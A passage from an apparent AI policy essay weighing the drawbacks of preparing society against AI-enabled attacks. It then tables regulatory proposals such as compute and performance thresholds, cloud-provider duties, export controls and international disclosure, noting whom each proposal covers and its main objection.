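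The approach has drawbacks. Taxpayers, hospitals and volunteers would bear much of the burden of defense while developers kept the profits, unless governments charged developers for it. Companies could also use the promise of better defenses to excuse careless releases. And some attacks may be so much easier to carry out than to stop that no affordable preparation is enough. In those cases, keeping the capability from spreading, even for a few months, would be very valuable.

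| Proposal | Small laboratories | Derivative models | Foreign developers | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold that falls as efficiency improves | Covers more, if the revenue test changes too | Little effect | Covers more, but enforcement stays weak | More reports about harmless models |
| Threshold based on performance | Yes | Yes, but includes trivial changes | On paper | Developers can't be sure before training |
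| Duties triggered by a dangerous skill | Yes | Yes, if someone tests them | On paper | Discourages testing unless a government does it |
| Short notice from small developers | Yes | Yes, for those who comply | Only those with business ties | Paperwork, and the worst actors won't file |
| Duties on cloud companies and hosting sites | Partly | Partly | When they use American services | Privacy, and an advantage for large cloud companies |
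| Government tests of widely used models | After release | The most popular ones | Yes, for open weights | Public money, and results may come too late |
| Export controls on chips and remote computing | No | No | Slow them, but reveal nothing | Lost sales, and harm to research if badly drafted |
| Antitrust protection in exchange for open weights | No | No, and creates more of them | Only by competing with them | Spreads capability and risks collusion |
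| International agreement on disclosure | If national laws cover them | If national laws cover them | Yes, if their governments enforce it | Slow, and depends on rival governments |
| Preparing society | Reduces harm, without disclosure | Reduces harm, without disclosure | Reduces harm, without disclosure | Expensive, slow, and not enough for every attack |
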